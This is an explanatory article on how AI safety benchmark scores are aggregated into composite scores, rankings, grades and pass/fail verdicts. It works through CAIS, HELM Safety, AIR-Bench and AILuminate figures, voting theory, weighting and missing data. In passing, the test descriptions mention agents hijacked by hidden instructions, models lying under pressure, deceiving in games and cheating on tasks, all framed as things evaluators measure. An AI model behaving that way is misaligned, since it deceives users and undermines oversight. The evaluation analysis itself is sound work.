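# Combining many AI safety metrics into one verdict

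## Safety metrics, verdicts, and a table of real scores

AI safety evaluation tests AI models for harmful or unreliable behaviour. Evaluators give a model a fixed set of tasks, such as requests for help with a weapon or attempts to trick it into leaking private data, and record how often it does the wrong thing. There are many tests because there are many kinds of harm, and a model that does well on one test may do badly on another. People who have to act on the results usually want a short summary, such as a single score, a ranking, a letter grade, or a yes or no. Producing that summary requires a rule for combining the results, and two sensible rules can give different answers from the same numbers.

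### What a safety metric measures

A safety metric is a number that measures one kind of harmful behaviour, or one safeguard, in a model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of how AI models behave on the company's tests. One of its metrics is the chance that a single jailbreak attempt (one or more prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards) works when the attacker wants help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Another metric is the share of runs in which an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, cheated to complete an ordinary task.

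Such a number applies only to the prompts in the test and the way the testers judged the replies. A model that refuses every chemical weapons request in the test may still answer one that the test doesn't include. A metric is also often an average. Gray Swan's cheating figure, for example, is the mean across 25 scenarios. Somebody has therefore decided how to combine results before anyone tries to reach an overall verdict, and the line between one metric and several is partly convention.

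### The forms a verdict takes, and who wants one

A verdict is a single output based on many metrics. An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns a table of metric scores into a verdict.

The most common verdict is probably the composite score, one number computed from several metrics, usually by averaging them. A composite lets people follow trends as well as compare models. For example, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports a separate Risk Index for each of four domains, and finds that the highest recorded value rose over a year by 31% in cyber offence and 38% in biological risk.

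A ranking shows the order of the models but not the distances between them, and one model comes first even when all of them are dangerous. Grades can avoid this if the graders hold to a fixed standard. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, uses a panel of experts to grade nine AI companies from A (4.0) to F (0). According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic came first with 2.66, only a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

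The last form is pass or fail. It throws away the most information, and it is the form that a decision finally needs.

Buyers want verdicts because they have to choose a supplier and cannot run the tests themselves. They may easily rely on a verdict about something other than what they need to know. eWeek warned that the Index grades do not certify how safely any individual model performs in production, since they mix technical risk assessment with matters such as a company's governance and transparency.

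Regulators mostly need a pass-or-fail verdict. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress that would each set up a testing regime for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any such model is released. The draft SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government-set safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary stop a release. An official with that power can only allow or block a release, however many tests inform the decision.

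Developers face the same choice earlier, when they decide whether to release a model. Several publish safety frameworks, which set out which test results should trigger which precautions. The Future of Life Institute found many of these vague. It urged OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable, and complained that xAI has no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. A company can therefore have metrics and thresholds but still lack a rule for turning them into a verdict.

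### Six tests and seven models

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, introduced a dashboard with a Risk Index for the most capable models in its newsletter issue *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*. The index is the plain average of six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. CAIS immediately used it to name the safest model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 33.6.

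The Future of Life Institute copied the dashboard's scores for newer models in May 2026 into the grading sheets that its panel worked from. The six tests measure the following:

- Agent Red Teaming: how easily attackers can turn an AI agent to bad ends, for example by hiding instructions in material that the agent reads.
- Virology refusal: how readily a model answers hazardous expert-level virology questions that it ought to refuse.
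- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) miscalibration: how far a model's stated confidence departs from its accuracy on 2,500 expert-written academic questions.
- MASK: how easily pressure gets a model to say what it does not believe.
- Machiavelli: how much a model deceives others in 30 text-based games.
- TextQuests harm: how prone a model is to wantonly harmful acts in text adventure games.

| Model (developer) | Agent Red Teaming | Virology refusal | HLE miscalibration | MASK | Machiavelli | TextQuests harm | Published average |
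|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 44.5 | 42.3 | 28.1 | 17.1 | 56.0 | 20.8 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 41.5 | 84.0 | 41.9 | 9.9 | 52.0 | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 90.1 | 43.9 | 42.5 | 48.3 | 53.7 | 3.9 | 47.1 |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 75.8 | 98.4 | 58.5 | 15.8 | 56.6 | 22.0 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 68.0 | 99.5 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 55.7 | 18.8 | 57.7 |
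| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 90.9 | 100 | 57.1 | 32.6 | 54.6 | 26.2 | 60.2 |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 90.91 | 100 | 80.5 | 58.6 | 66.1 | 19.5 | 69.3 |

Newer models have since replaced these. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported the arrival of GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5 in July, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon followed in November. The table is useful for seeing how aggregation rules behave, but not for judging which model is safest today.

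The last column can provide a score, a ranking or a pass/fail verdict. Opus 4.7 scores 34.8 and ranks first, and an arbitrary pass mark of 50 would pass three models and fail four. On the six individual tests, though, GPT-5.5 has the best score on three, Opus 4.7 on two and Grok 4.3 on one. Grok is by far the most restrained model in the text adventures, but it does hardly better than the two worst models on Agent Red Teaming. Readers can't infer either result from its average of 47.1.

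The Future of Life Institute defines the virology score as the rate at which models refuse hazardous questions, but the Center for AI Safety describes it as a measure of how useful models are at answering them. Only the second description fits this index, where lower scores are safer, so Gemini's 99.5 is close to the worst possible score.

The difference would change which model ranks safest. If the figures were refusal rates, one would have to subtract each from 100 before averaging. Reversing that one scale would rank GPT-5.5 safest, with an average of about 31, ahead of Opus 4.7 with about 37.

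### Four composites, three safest models

The CAIS average is one of four composites in the same grading sheets. HELM Safety, from Stanford University, averages five tests that cover risks such as violence, fraud and harassment. AIR-Bench, also from Stanford, measures how often a model appropriately refuses a request, using 5,694 tests in 314 risk categories taken from government regulations and company policies. TrustLLM, by 45 research institutions, covers six dimensions of trustworthiness, including truthfulness, fairness and privacy. The maximum score on each of these three is 1, and higher is safer.

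| Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS average (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 (five tests) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
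| Mistral Large | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

Alibaba Cloud's Qwen3.6 Max ranks as the safest model on HELM Safety, GLM 5.1 on AIR-Bench, and Opus 4.7 on both TrustLLM and the CAIS average. Someone could therefore call any of these three models the safest and cite a respectable source. GPT-5.5 comes second on three of the four composites, and Mistral Large comes last on all of them.

Some of the differences between these rankings may be noise. The top three models on HELM Safety are within 0.02 of each other, seven of the eight models on TrustLLM are within 0.05, and the sheets give no margins of error. Chance could well have decided which model came first on HELM Safety. It is a much less likely explanation for the results of GLM 5.1, which leads AIR-Bench with 0.94 but is sixth on HELM Safety with 0.81, or Qwen3.6 Max, which is first on HELM Safety but fifth on the CAIS average.

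A better explanation is that the composites measure different things. AIR-Bench rewards refusal. HELM Safety includes XSTest, which tests the balance between harmlessness and helpfulness. GLM 5.1 scored only 0.46 on XSTest, its worst result in the suite. A model that refuses very freely would show this pattern. Yet GLM 5.1 also scored 98.4 on the CAIS virology test, so it seems to refuse most of AIR-Bench's requests but answer nearly all of the dangerous virology questions. Qwen3.6 Max, which scored a near-perfect 0.98 on HELM Safety, scored 99.5 on virology. These models refuse dangerous requests in some areas and hardly at all in others, so a composite score depends on which areas its makers included.

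Missing scores can also change a model's rank. Qwen3.6 Max has no score for Agent Red Teaming, so the six-test table omits it, and its published CAIS average of 56.32 covers the other five tests. If it had matched the best of the seven other models on the missing test, it would have averaged 53.9 and ranked fourth out of eight. If it had matched the worst, it would have averaged 62.1 and ranked seventh.

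Gemini 3.1 Pro has a similar problem on HELM Safety. The sheet records a 0.00 for it on a test of social bias, but the published composite of 0.87 equals the mean of its other four scores. Counting the zero would give 0.70 and put Gemini seventh of eight. It is hard to tell whether the zero reflects biased answers or a failed test run. Leaving it out may have been right, but the composite does not show that someone made that choice. Gemini's AIR-Bench score of 0.77 is lower than all four of the domain scores printed under it, which run from 0.81 to 0.85, so it cannot be a weighted average of them.

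The four composites differ on first place even though each is some kind of average. The choice of tests is enough to cause this, without using a different type of rule.

### Metrics as voters, models as candidates

Combining conflicting rankings into one is an old problem in social choice theory, which studies how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions such as election results. Its mathematical literature goes back to the 1780s, and researchers have recently applied it to AI testing. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats models as candidates and tasks as voters. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats metrics as the voters. Each metric ranks the models from best score to worst, and the aggregation rule is the voting system. The CAIS table has six voters and seven candidates, and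 the Machiavelli ballot ranks GPT-5.5 first, Grok 4.3 second, DeepSeek V4 Pro third, and so on down to Mistral Large.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, explain the idea with a pentathlon in which three contestants compete in archery, basketball, cycling, synchronised swimming and tennis. Cycling is scored by speed, basketball by baskets, and swimming partly by artistic expression. Nobody knows how to convert baskets into seconds of cycling, but each event awards gold, silver and bronze, so it can be treated as a vote that ranks the contestants. The same medals can give different results depending on how the votes are counted. If the judges compare contestants two at a time and look for one who beats each rival in most events, contestant C wins outright. If they count first places, A and C tie.

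The analogy with elections has limits, because benchmarks, unlike citizens, have no claim to an equal vote. An evaluator who worries about pandemics may fairly count the virology test double, and Lanctot and colleagues regard this freedom to set the weights as an advantage. The evaluator also chooses which tests to include, whereas a fair election would not let a returning officer choose the voters. HELM Safety, AIR-Bench, TrustLLM and CAIS evaluated much the same models using different sets of tests.

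Zhang and Hardt use the analogy to divide aggregation rules into two classes. Cardinal rules use the size of the scores. The plain average is the standard case: if $s_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on metric $j$, and there are $n$ metrics, the model's composite is

$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}$$

and the ranking follows from sorting the composites. Ordinal rules use only which model beats which on each metric. They replace every score with a rank and work from the ranks alone. Zhang and Hardt's examples are BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks that ranks models by average accuracy, and the original HELM benchmark, which compares any two models by how often one ranks above the other.

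GPT-5.5's virology score shows how ordinal rules differ from averaging. Its score of 84.0 is third best, between Grok 4.3 at 43.9 and GLM 5.1 at 98.4. If it had scored 44 or 98 instead, it would still be third, so the verdict under any ordinal rule would not change. But a score of 44 would make its average 35.6, nearly tied with Opus 4.7, while a score of 98 would make it 44.6, clearly in second place. An ordinal rule doesn't take into account whether GPT-5.5 is nearly as cautious about virology as the best models or nearly as careless as the worst.

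That loss is serious when the scores measure danger. A cardinal rule avoids it but makes the strong assumption that a point on one test is worth a point on another. The average of the CAIS table counts ten points of overconfidence on exam questions the same as ten points of willingness to help with hazardous virology. Few people would defend that weighting if asked directly. Zhang and Hardt add that tests differ in difficulty even when their scales look alike, so an average rewards developers more for progress on the tests where progress is easier. The main attraction of ordinal rules is that they don't need to equate points on different tests, but they make a model's rank depend on which other models are in the comparison.

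Most benchmarks treat scores as cardinal without much argument. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) say in *Vote'n'Rank* that benchmarks which rank systems by their mean score follow "unspoken utilitarian principles". A utilitarian adds up welfare across people, and the total does not depend on who has it. A mean adds up safety across tests in the same way, so a model can make up for a terrible result on one test with good results on the rest.

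## Weighted sums and averages

A plain average gives every metric the same weight. An evaluator who thinks some harms matter more than others can let the weights differ. If $w_j$ is the weight on metric $j$, the composite score of model $i$ is

$$C_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\, s_{ij}$$

With every weight equal to $1/n$, this is the average again.

### The expected-harm argument

The best argument for adding up scores comes from decision theory. Suppose each score were the probability that a model causes a particular harm within a year, and each weight were the size of that harm in some common unit. The weighted sum would then be the model's expected harm. For example, a 1% chance of a $10 million harm and a 20% chance of a $100,000 harm give an expected harm of $100,000 + $20,000 = $120,000. Someone who wants to minimize expected harm should pick the model with the lowest total.

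The harms don't need to be independent for this to work. A model that is easy to hijack may also be likely to leak data, but expected values add up regardless. However, the argument assumes that two harms together are no worse than the same two apart, and that the decision maker cares about the average outcome rather than the worst one. These simplifications may be tolerable. The bigger problem is that real scores and weights rarely resemble the probabilities and severities of harms.

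*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. A pass/fail rate counts a reply that insults someone and a reply that explains how to grow a pathogen as one failure each. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those include a principled justification for their levels. An evaluator who wants severity weights must therefore usually find them elsewhere.

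A failure rate on a test is also not the probability of harm in use, because that depends on how often people make the request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Their example is Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. It failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 15.2% of those for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. But sexual content made up about 5.9% of real queries and self-harm 0.05%. Multiplying gives roughly one failure per 90,000 queries for self-harm and one per 110 for sexual content, which is an 800-fold difference. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, but it does not follow from the formula.)

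The same paper has a worked case that shows what a proper weight would look like. It estimates the yearly legal cost of copyright failures by GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on a medium-sized platform:

- The model failed on 0.6% of the relevant test prompts.
- About 1% of real queries are of the relevant adversarial kind.
- About 0.2% of infringements lead to litigation.
- The platform handles about 3.6 million queries a year.
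- The average award is about $31,600.

The product is about $14,000 a year, which Yu and colleagues round to $10,000. The first number is the failure rate, and the product of the others is its weight. On these figures, each percentage point of failure costs about $23,000 a year, and a platform with ten times the traffic should use ten times the weight. The estimate is rough and covers legal costs rather than harm, but it converts a failure rate into dollars, which can be added to other costs.

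Including exposure makes a popular model look worse. Yu and colleagues also tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios involving suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time. The researchers still estimated that the burden of potential harm was about 14 times greater for the OpenAI model, mostly because they attributed 59% of use to ChatGPT and 3% to Claude. That estimate might be useful to a regulator, but not to a school choosing between the two models, because its pupils would use whichever one it chose.

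Harm also may not be proportional to the score. Suppose an attacker can try ten times, and each attempt succeeds independently with the measured probability. Cutting that probability from 90% to 50% hardly helps, because the attacker still has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once. Cutting it from 5% to 1% lowers that chance from 40% to about 10%. A weighted sum would count the first improvement as ten times as large as the second.

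A sum gives zero weight to any harm that nobody tested for. Yu and colleagues classed 170 of the 210 benchmarks as testing only for known and well-understood risks.

Adding would be the right operation if the numbers were probabilities of harm, weighted by the severity of each harm. But the six numbers in the CAIS average are not probabilities of harm (one is the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy), and nobody derived their weights from severity, so the expected-harm argument gives the average little support.

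### Safe and unsafe prompts in one score

Some tests, such as XSTest, one of the five in HELM Safety, mix prompts that a model should refuse with harmless ones that it should answer. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to "kill" a Docker process, which means stopping a program. A model that refuses this request makes a mistake, but not a dangerous one.

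Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that combining needless refusals and harmful answers into one number involves two hidden choices. One is how heavily to weight a needless refusal compared with a harmful answer. The other is the base rate, the share of requests that are unsafe. A test with mostly safe prompts favours a permissive model, while one with mostly unsafe prompts favours a cautious model.

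According to LLM Stats' *XSTest*, the test has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. A cautious model that refuses 10% of the safe prompts and answers 2% of the unsafe ones would make 25 + 4 = 29 mistakes. A permissive model that refuses 2% of the safe prompts and answers 12% of the unsafe ones would make 5 + 24 = 29, so the two would tie if every mistake counted the same. If the test had 200 safe prompts and 250 unsafe ones instead, the cautious model would be ahead, with 25 mistakes to 34.

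Real traffic probably looks very different. If one request in 1,000 were unsafe, the cautious model would make about 800 more needless refusals per 10,000 requests than the permissive one and prevent one harmful answer. It would be the better choice only if a harmful answer were at least 800 times as bad as a needless refusal. That seems clearly true of help with a biological weapon and false of a rude joke. Reynolds recommends reporting the two error rates separately and treating any combination of them as a new claim that must be justified for a particular use.

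### Compensation

Every weighted sum allows compensation, since a good score on one metric can make up for a bad score on another. The ratio of two metrics' weights determines how many points on one offset a point on the other. In the CAIS average, a point on any metric offsets a point on any other. GPT-5.5 beats Grok 4.3 by 4.8 points overall even though it is 40.1 points worse on virology and 20.5 points worse on TextQuests. It is also 48.6 points better on Agent Red Teaming and 38.4 points better on MASK, which makes up for those deficits.

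If the expected-harm premises held, it would be fine for a gain on one metric to offset a loss on another. A model that causes much less fraud and slightly more defamation may do less harm overall. People object to this compensation mainly when the trade-off looks absurd, for instance when honesty under pressure offsets willingness to answer dangerous virology questions.

For any given table of models, a large enough weight on virology will stop the other metrics from outweighing any difference in virology scores. But the other metrics will then only break ties, and if a new model's virology score differs only slightly from another's, they could still outweigh that difference. An evaluator who wants to rule out such trades altogether needs a different sort of rule, such as a minimum standard on each metric.

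### Why equal weights do not give equal influence

The seven models score between 42.3 and 100 on virology and between 52.0 and 66.1 on Machiavelli, where six of them are within 4.6 points of each other. Each test has a weight of one sixth, so the gap between the best and worst models changes the final average by 9.6 points for virology and 2.4 for Machiavelli.

One way to measure a test's influence is to calculate how much of the variation in the models' totals comes from it. The usual formula divides the covariance between the test's scores and the totals by the variance of the totals. The shares add up to 100%, apart from rounding.

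| Test | Best to worst score | Nominal weight | Share of variation in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology refusal | 57.7 points | 17% | 30% |
| Agent Red Teaming | 49.4 points | 17% | 23% |
| HLE miscalibration | 52.4 points | 17% | 22% |
| MASK | 48.7 points | 17% | 19% |
| Machiavelli | 14.1 points | 17% | 4% |
| TextQuests harm | 22.3 points | 17% | 1% |

Together, the two game-based tests have a third of the nominal weight but about 6% of the influence, and leaving both out would not change the order of any two models. TextQuests has less influence than Machiavelli, even though its scores are more spread out, because the models that behave well in its games often don't do well on other tests. Their gains on TextQuests mostly offset their losses elsewhere.

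If today's models really are about equally deceptive, deception should have little effect on which one a buyer picks, and the average gives it the right influence. But the narrow range of scores may be a product of the test. Perhaps the games reward deception so heavily that nearly every model deceives about half the time, and a different set of games would produce a wider range. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

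A common remedy is min-max scaling, which stretches every metric to run from 0 for the lowest score in the table to 1 for the highest:

$$s'_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij} - \min_k s_{kj}}{\max_k s_{kj} - \min_k s_{kj}}$$

Every metric then has the same range. This doesn't change the order of the seven models, with GLM 5.1 fourth at 0.584 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fifth at 0.631.

The end points depend on which models are in the table, so removing one model can change the order of the others. Grok 4.3's 3.9 on TextQuests is by far the lowest score, and without it the range on that test shrinks from 22.3 points to 7.4. Gemini's 3.2-point lead over GLM on TextQuests is then worth 0.43 on the scaled metric instead of 0.14. That is just enough for Gemini to overtake GLM, at 0.519 against 0.521, even though neither model's scores have changed. Under the plain average, GLM leads by 3.2 points with or without Grok.

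Min-max scaling also turns small differences into large ones. Without Mistral Large, the other six models' 4.6-point range on Machiavelli would fill the whole scale from 0 to 1 and count as much as the 57.7-point range on virology. Dividing each metric by its standard deviation has similar problems, because the standard deviation also depends on which models are in the table. It seems better to fix the end points in advance, at 0 and 100 or at two meaningful scores, and then debate the weights openly.

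### Units and the geometric mean

Metrics differ in spread partly because they use different units, and changing the unit of even one metric can change which model has the lower sum. For example, if models P and Q have harm rates of (1, 4) and (3, 3) on two metrics, P has the lower sum, 5 against 6. Suppose the second metric counts harmful actions per game, and the evaluators switch to games three times as long. If the models behave as before, the scores become (1, 12) and (3, 9), and Q has the lower sum, 12 against 13.

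The reversal happens because equal weights don't account for the metrics' units. Severity weights would prevent it. In an expected-harm calculation, a weight is the harm per unit of score, so if a change of units triples the second metric's scores, its weight should fall to a third of its previous value, and the sums return to 5 and 6.

Multiplying the scores avoids the problem without any adjustment. The products are 4 for P and 9 for Q before the change, and 12 and 27 after it. Tripling one metric triples both products, so P stays ahead. The geometric mean is the $n$th root of the product of $n$ scores, so it gives the same order.

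Udo Ebert and Heinz Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful Environmental Indices*, showed that this is essentially the only solution. Their subject was how to combine measures such as the levels of different pollutants. They considered ratio scales, on which zero is fixed but the unit is arbitrary, as with weight or length. If all scores are positive, if small changes in the scores never cause jumps in the ordering, and if the ordering must survive a separate change of unit on every metric, then the index has to order options in the same way as a weighted geometric mean:

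$$G_i = \prod_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}^{\,a_j}$$

Taking logarithms shows why. Changing the unit of a metric multiplies its column by a constant, which adds a constant to the column's logarithms. If no such shift changes the ordering, the ordering can depend only on the differences between two models' logarithms. If two sets of differences are each an improvement, then making both changes in turn is also an improvement, and so is making half of either change. If the ordering is also continuous, it must rank models by a weighted sum of logarithms, which is the logarithm of $G_i$.

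Ebert and Welsch found that if the zero points are arbitrary as well as the units, as with temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, the only meaningful orderings are those that follow one metric and ignore the rest. An ordinary mean remains meaningful when all the metrics share one scale, because any change of unit then affects them equally. Reporting six metrics as percentages does not give them a shared scale, because a percentage of prompts, a percentage of games and a calibration error have little in common except being expressed out of 100.

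The theorem removes the need to choose units, but the evaluator must still choose the weights, which appear as the exponents $a_j$. If the exponents are equal, halving any harm rate counts the same as halving any other, so cutting one harm from 60% to 30% counts the same as cutting another from 0.2% to 0.1%. This is also a strong assumption, and it is hard to reconcile with expected harm, since the first cut may prevent hundreds of times as many incidents.

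On the CAIS table, the geometric mean swaps second and third place. Opus 4.7 stays first with 31.9, but Grok 4.3 moves ahead of GPT-5.5, with 34.5 against 35.0, because of its 3.9 on TextQuests. A score of 4.3 on that test would put Grok back in third, even though the 0.4-point difference would change its ordinary average by less than 0.1.

This sensitivity becomes a defect when a score is zero. A model that scores zero on one harm has a product of zero, so no other model can beat it, however badly it does on the other harms. Small tests can also easily produce zeros. A model with no failures on 100 prompts could well have a true failure rate of 2%. Some evaluators might add a small constant to every score to avoid zeros, but the ranking can then depend on the constant and, again, on the units.

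Evaluators can also change the ranking by measuring safety instead of harm. Subtracting every CAIS score from 100, so that higher is better, and then taking the geometric mean puts GPT-5.5 back in second place, with 51.1 to Grok's 44.1. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Large both fall to zero because they scored the maximum of 100 on virology. A single low score can pull a geometric mean down sharply, which hurts a model with one terrible result when the scores measure safety but helps a model with one excellent result when they measure harm. Someone worried about the worst failure would presumably want the safety form. Ebert and Welsch's result does not help with the choice, because subtracting from 100 is not a change of unit.

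### Missing scores

A weighted sum needs a score for every model on every test, but published tables often have gaps, such as Qwen3.6 Max's missing Agent Red Teaming score. Averaging Qwen's other five scores is equivalent to filling the gap with their average, 56.3. The seven other models averaged 71.7 on Agent Red Teaming, which is a hard test, so this amounts to assuming that Qwen would have done unusually well.

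Qwen ranks ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which averages 57.7 over all six tests. Qwen would need to score below 64.5 on its missing test to stay ahead. Only Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored that low. Using the other models' average for the missing score would give Qwen an overall average of 58.9 and put it behind Gemini.

A fairer comparison averages only the five tests that all eight models took. Gemini then scores 55.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 54.1, which puts both ahead of Qwen. Qwen falls from fifth place to seventh, above only Mistral Large. However, this method discards the other models' Agent Red Teaming scores. It also gives developers a reason to skip tests they expect their models to do badly on, although nothing suggests that Alibaba did so here.

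Gemini is listed with a score of 0.00, rather than a missing score, on BBQ, HELM Safety's test of social bias. Kaiyom and colleagues state HELM's rule as the mean over all benchmark scores, which would include this zero and give Gemini 0.70. The published figure is 0.87, and they do not mention any exception that would explain it.

A failed test run still looks much more likely than an extremely prejudiced model. BBQ asks multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups, each with three possible answers, so random guessing would get about a third right. Stanford AIMS's *BBQ* lists 999 questions in HELM's version, and a model is very unlikely to choose a wrong answer to every one. HELM also counts only exact matches as correct, so a model that always replied in the wrong format would score zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an earlier model in the same series, scored 0.96, according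 to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025).

If that is right, leaving out the zero was sensible. But Mistral Large scored 0.14 on BBQ, which is also well below chance and may have a similar cause. Its published composite of 0.67 includes that score. Without it, the composite would be about 0.81, level with GLM 5.1. Whoever publishes the composite should state the rule for excluding broken results and apply it to every model.

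### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, turns an average into a grade. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe the method. The official test has 12,000 secret prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards, such as violent crime, suicide and self-harm, defamation, and indiscriminate weapons. A group of AI models judges whether each response breaks the rules. The system's score is the percentage of all its responses that do:

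$$S = \frac{N_{\text{unsafe}}}{N_{\text{total}}} \times 100\%$$

Every hazard has the same number of prompts, so this pooled rate equals the plain average of the 12 hazards' separate rates. A response that helps someone build a chemical weapon therefore counts as much as one that gives financial advice without a disclaimer.

The next step divides the score by a reference system's score, giving a ratio $S^*$. The reference score is the worse of the two scores from the best-scoring pair of systems with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters.

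| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses break the rules |
| Very Good | $S^*$ of 0.5 or less |
| Good | $S^*$ between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | $S^*$ from 1.5 up to 3 |
| Poor | $S^*$ of 3 or more |

Only the top grade has a fixed standard. Suppose the reference system breaks the rules 2% of the time. A system with a rate of 1% is Very Good and one with 2.5% is Good. If better small models appear and the reference improves to 0.8%, the first system drops to Good and the second to Poor, although neither has changed. Ghosh and colleagues intend this because they want expectations to rise with the state of the art. But readers can't learn much about how often a system misbehaves from a grade without a date. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns readers that a good grade means a system is no riskier than the reference, not that it is free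 of risk.

Because the rate is pooled, good results on some hazards can offset bad results on another. With a reference rate of 2%, a system can break the rules in 120 of 12,000 responses and still be graded Very Good. All 120 failures could be on the 1,000 prompts about indiscriminate weapons, a failure rate of 12%. AILuminate also publishes a grade for each hazard, which would reveal this. But the designers created the single top-level grade for non-specialists who need a yes or no on whether to buy or release a system, and they are the readers least likely to check the grades for each hazard.

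Dividing by a reference has the advantage of cancelling some measurement error. The AI judges flag too many safe responses as unsafe, and Ghosh and colleagues point out that this bias also affects the reference's score. The error would cancel completely if it multiplied both scores by the same factor, but wrongly flagging safe responses is closer to adding a constant to both. Suppose the true rate of unsafe responses is 0.5% for a system and 1% for the reference. If the judges wrongly flag 2% of safe responses, the measured rates are about 2.5% and 3%, and the ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.84. The system then gets a grade of Good when it deserves Very Good. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the margin of error can cover more than one grade.

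The first published results show how much a grade can depend on the reference. Google's Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model small enough to be a candidate for the reference, received Very Good, so it must have broken the rules at most half as often as the reference. Since the reference takes the worse of the two best small systems, the runner-up must have broken the rules at least twice as often as Gemma, and every system was graded against it. If the runner-up had matched Gemma, Gemma's grade would have been Good.

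## How far the verdict depends on the weights

Weight sensitivity is how much a verdict changes when the evaluator changes the weights but keeps the scores the same. Measurement noise is variation in the scores themselves, which would differ slightly if the evaluator reran the test or used a different sample of prompts. Either can reverse the ranking of two models with similar composite scores. Running more prompts can reduce noise, but it can't determine how much a lie matters compared with an answer to a dangerous virology question, because that depends partly on what the evaluator values.

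### Dropping one test at a time

The simplest check is to leave out each test in turn, average the other five, and see which models change places. On the CAIS table it gives the following results:

| Test left out | Changes in the order | Opus 4.7's lead over second place |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 7.5 |
| Agent Red Teaming | Grok 4.3 passes GPT-5.5; DeepSeek V4 Pro passes Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.6 |
| Virology refusal | GLM 5.1 passes Grok 4.3 | 0.6 |
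| HLE miscalibration | None | 6.2 |
| MASK | Grok 4.3 passes GPT-5.5; Gemini 3.1 Pro passes GLM 5.1 | 8.5 |
| Machiavelli | None | 9.8 |
| TextQuests harm | None | 8.3 |

Opus 4.7 always comes first and Mistral Large always comes last, but the rankings between them are less stable. With the virology test included, Grok 4.3 beats GLM 5.1 by 47.1 to 54.5 (lower is better), but without it GLM 5.1 wins by 45.7 to 47.7. Removing the test also shrinks Opus 4.7's lead over GPT-5.5 from 7.5 points to 0.6. This dependence on the virology test is a concern because the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute describe its scale in opposite ways.

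Leaving a test out cuts its weight to zero, which is a drastic change. If the other five tests keep equal weights, Grok stays ahead of GLM as long as virology has more than about 3.5% of the total weight. The check can also miss reversals caused by raising a weight. For example, leaving out MASK widens Grok's lead over GLM to 15.4 points, but giving MASK a third of the total weight puts GLM ahead.

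### Drawing weights at random

A broader check is to draw thousands of random sets of weights, rank the models under each, and count how often the order changes. Researchers usually draw from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which in its simplest form makes every set of non-negative weights that adds up to 1 equally likely. *How Stable Is a PNT Resilience Score?* (2026), on positioning, navigation and timing systems, reports the share of draws in which the winner differs from the most common winner.

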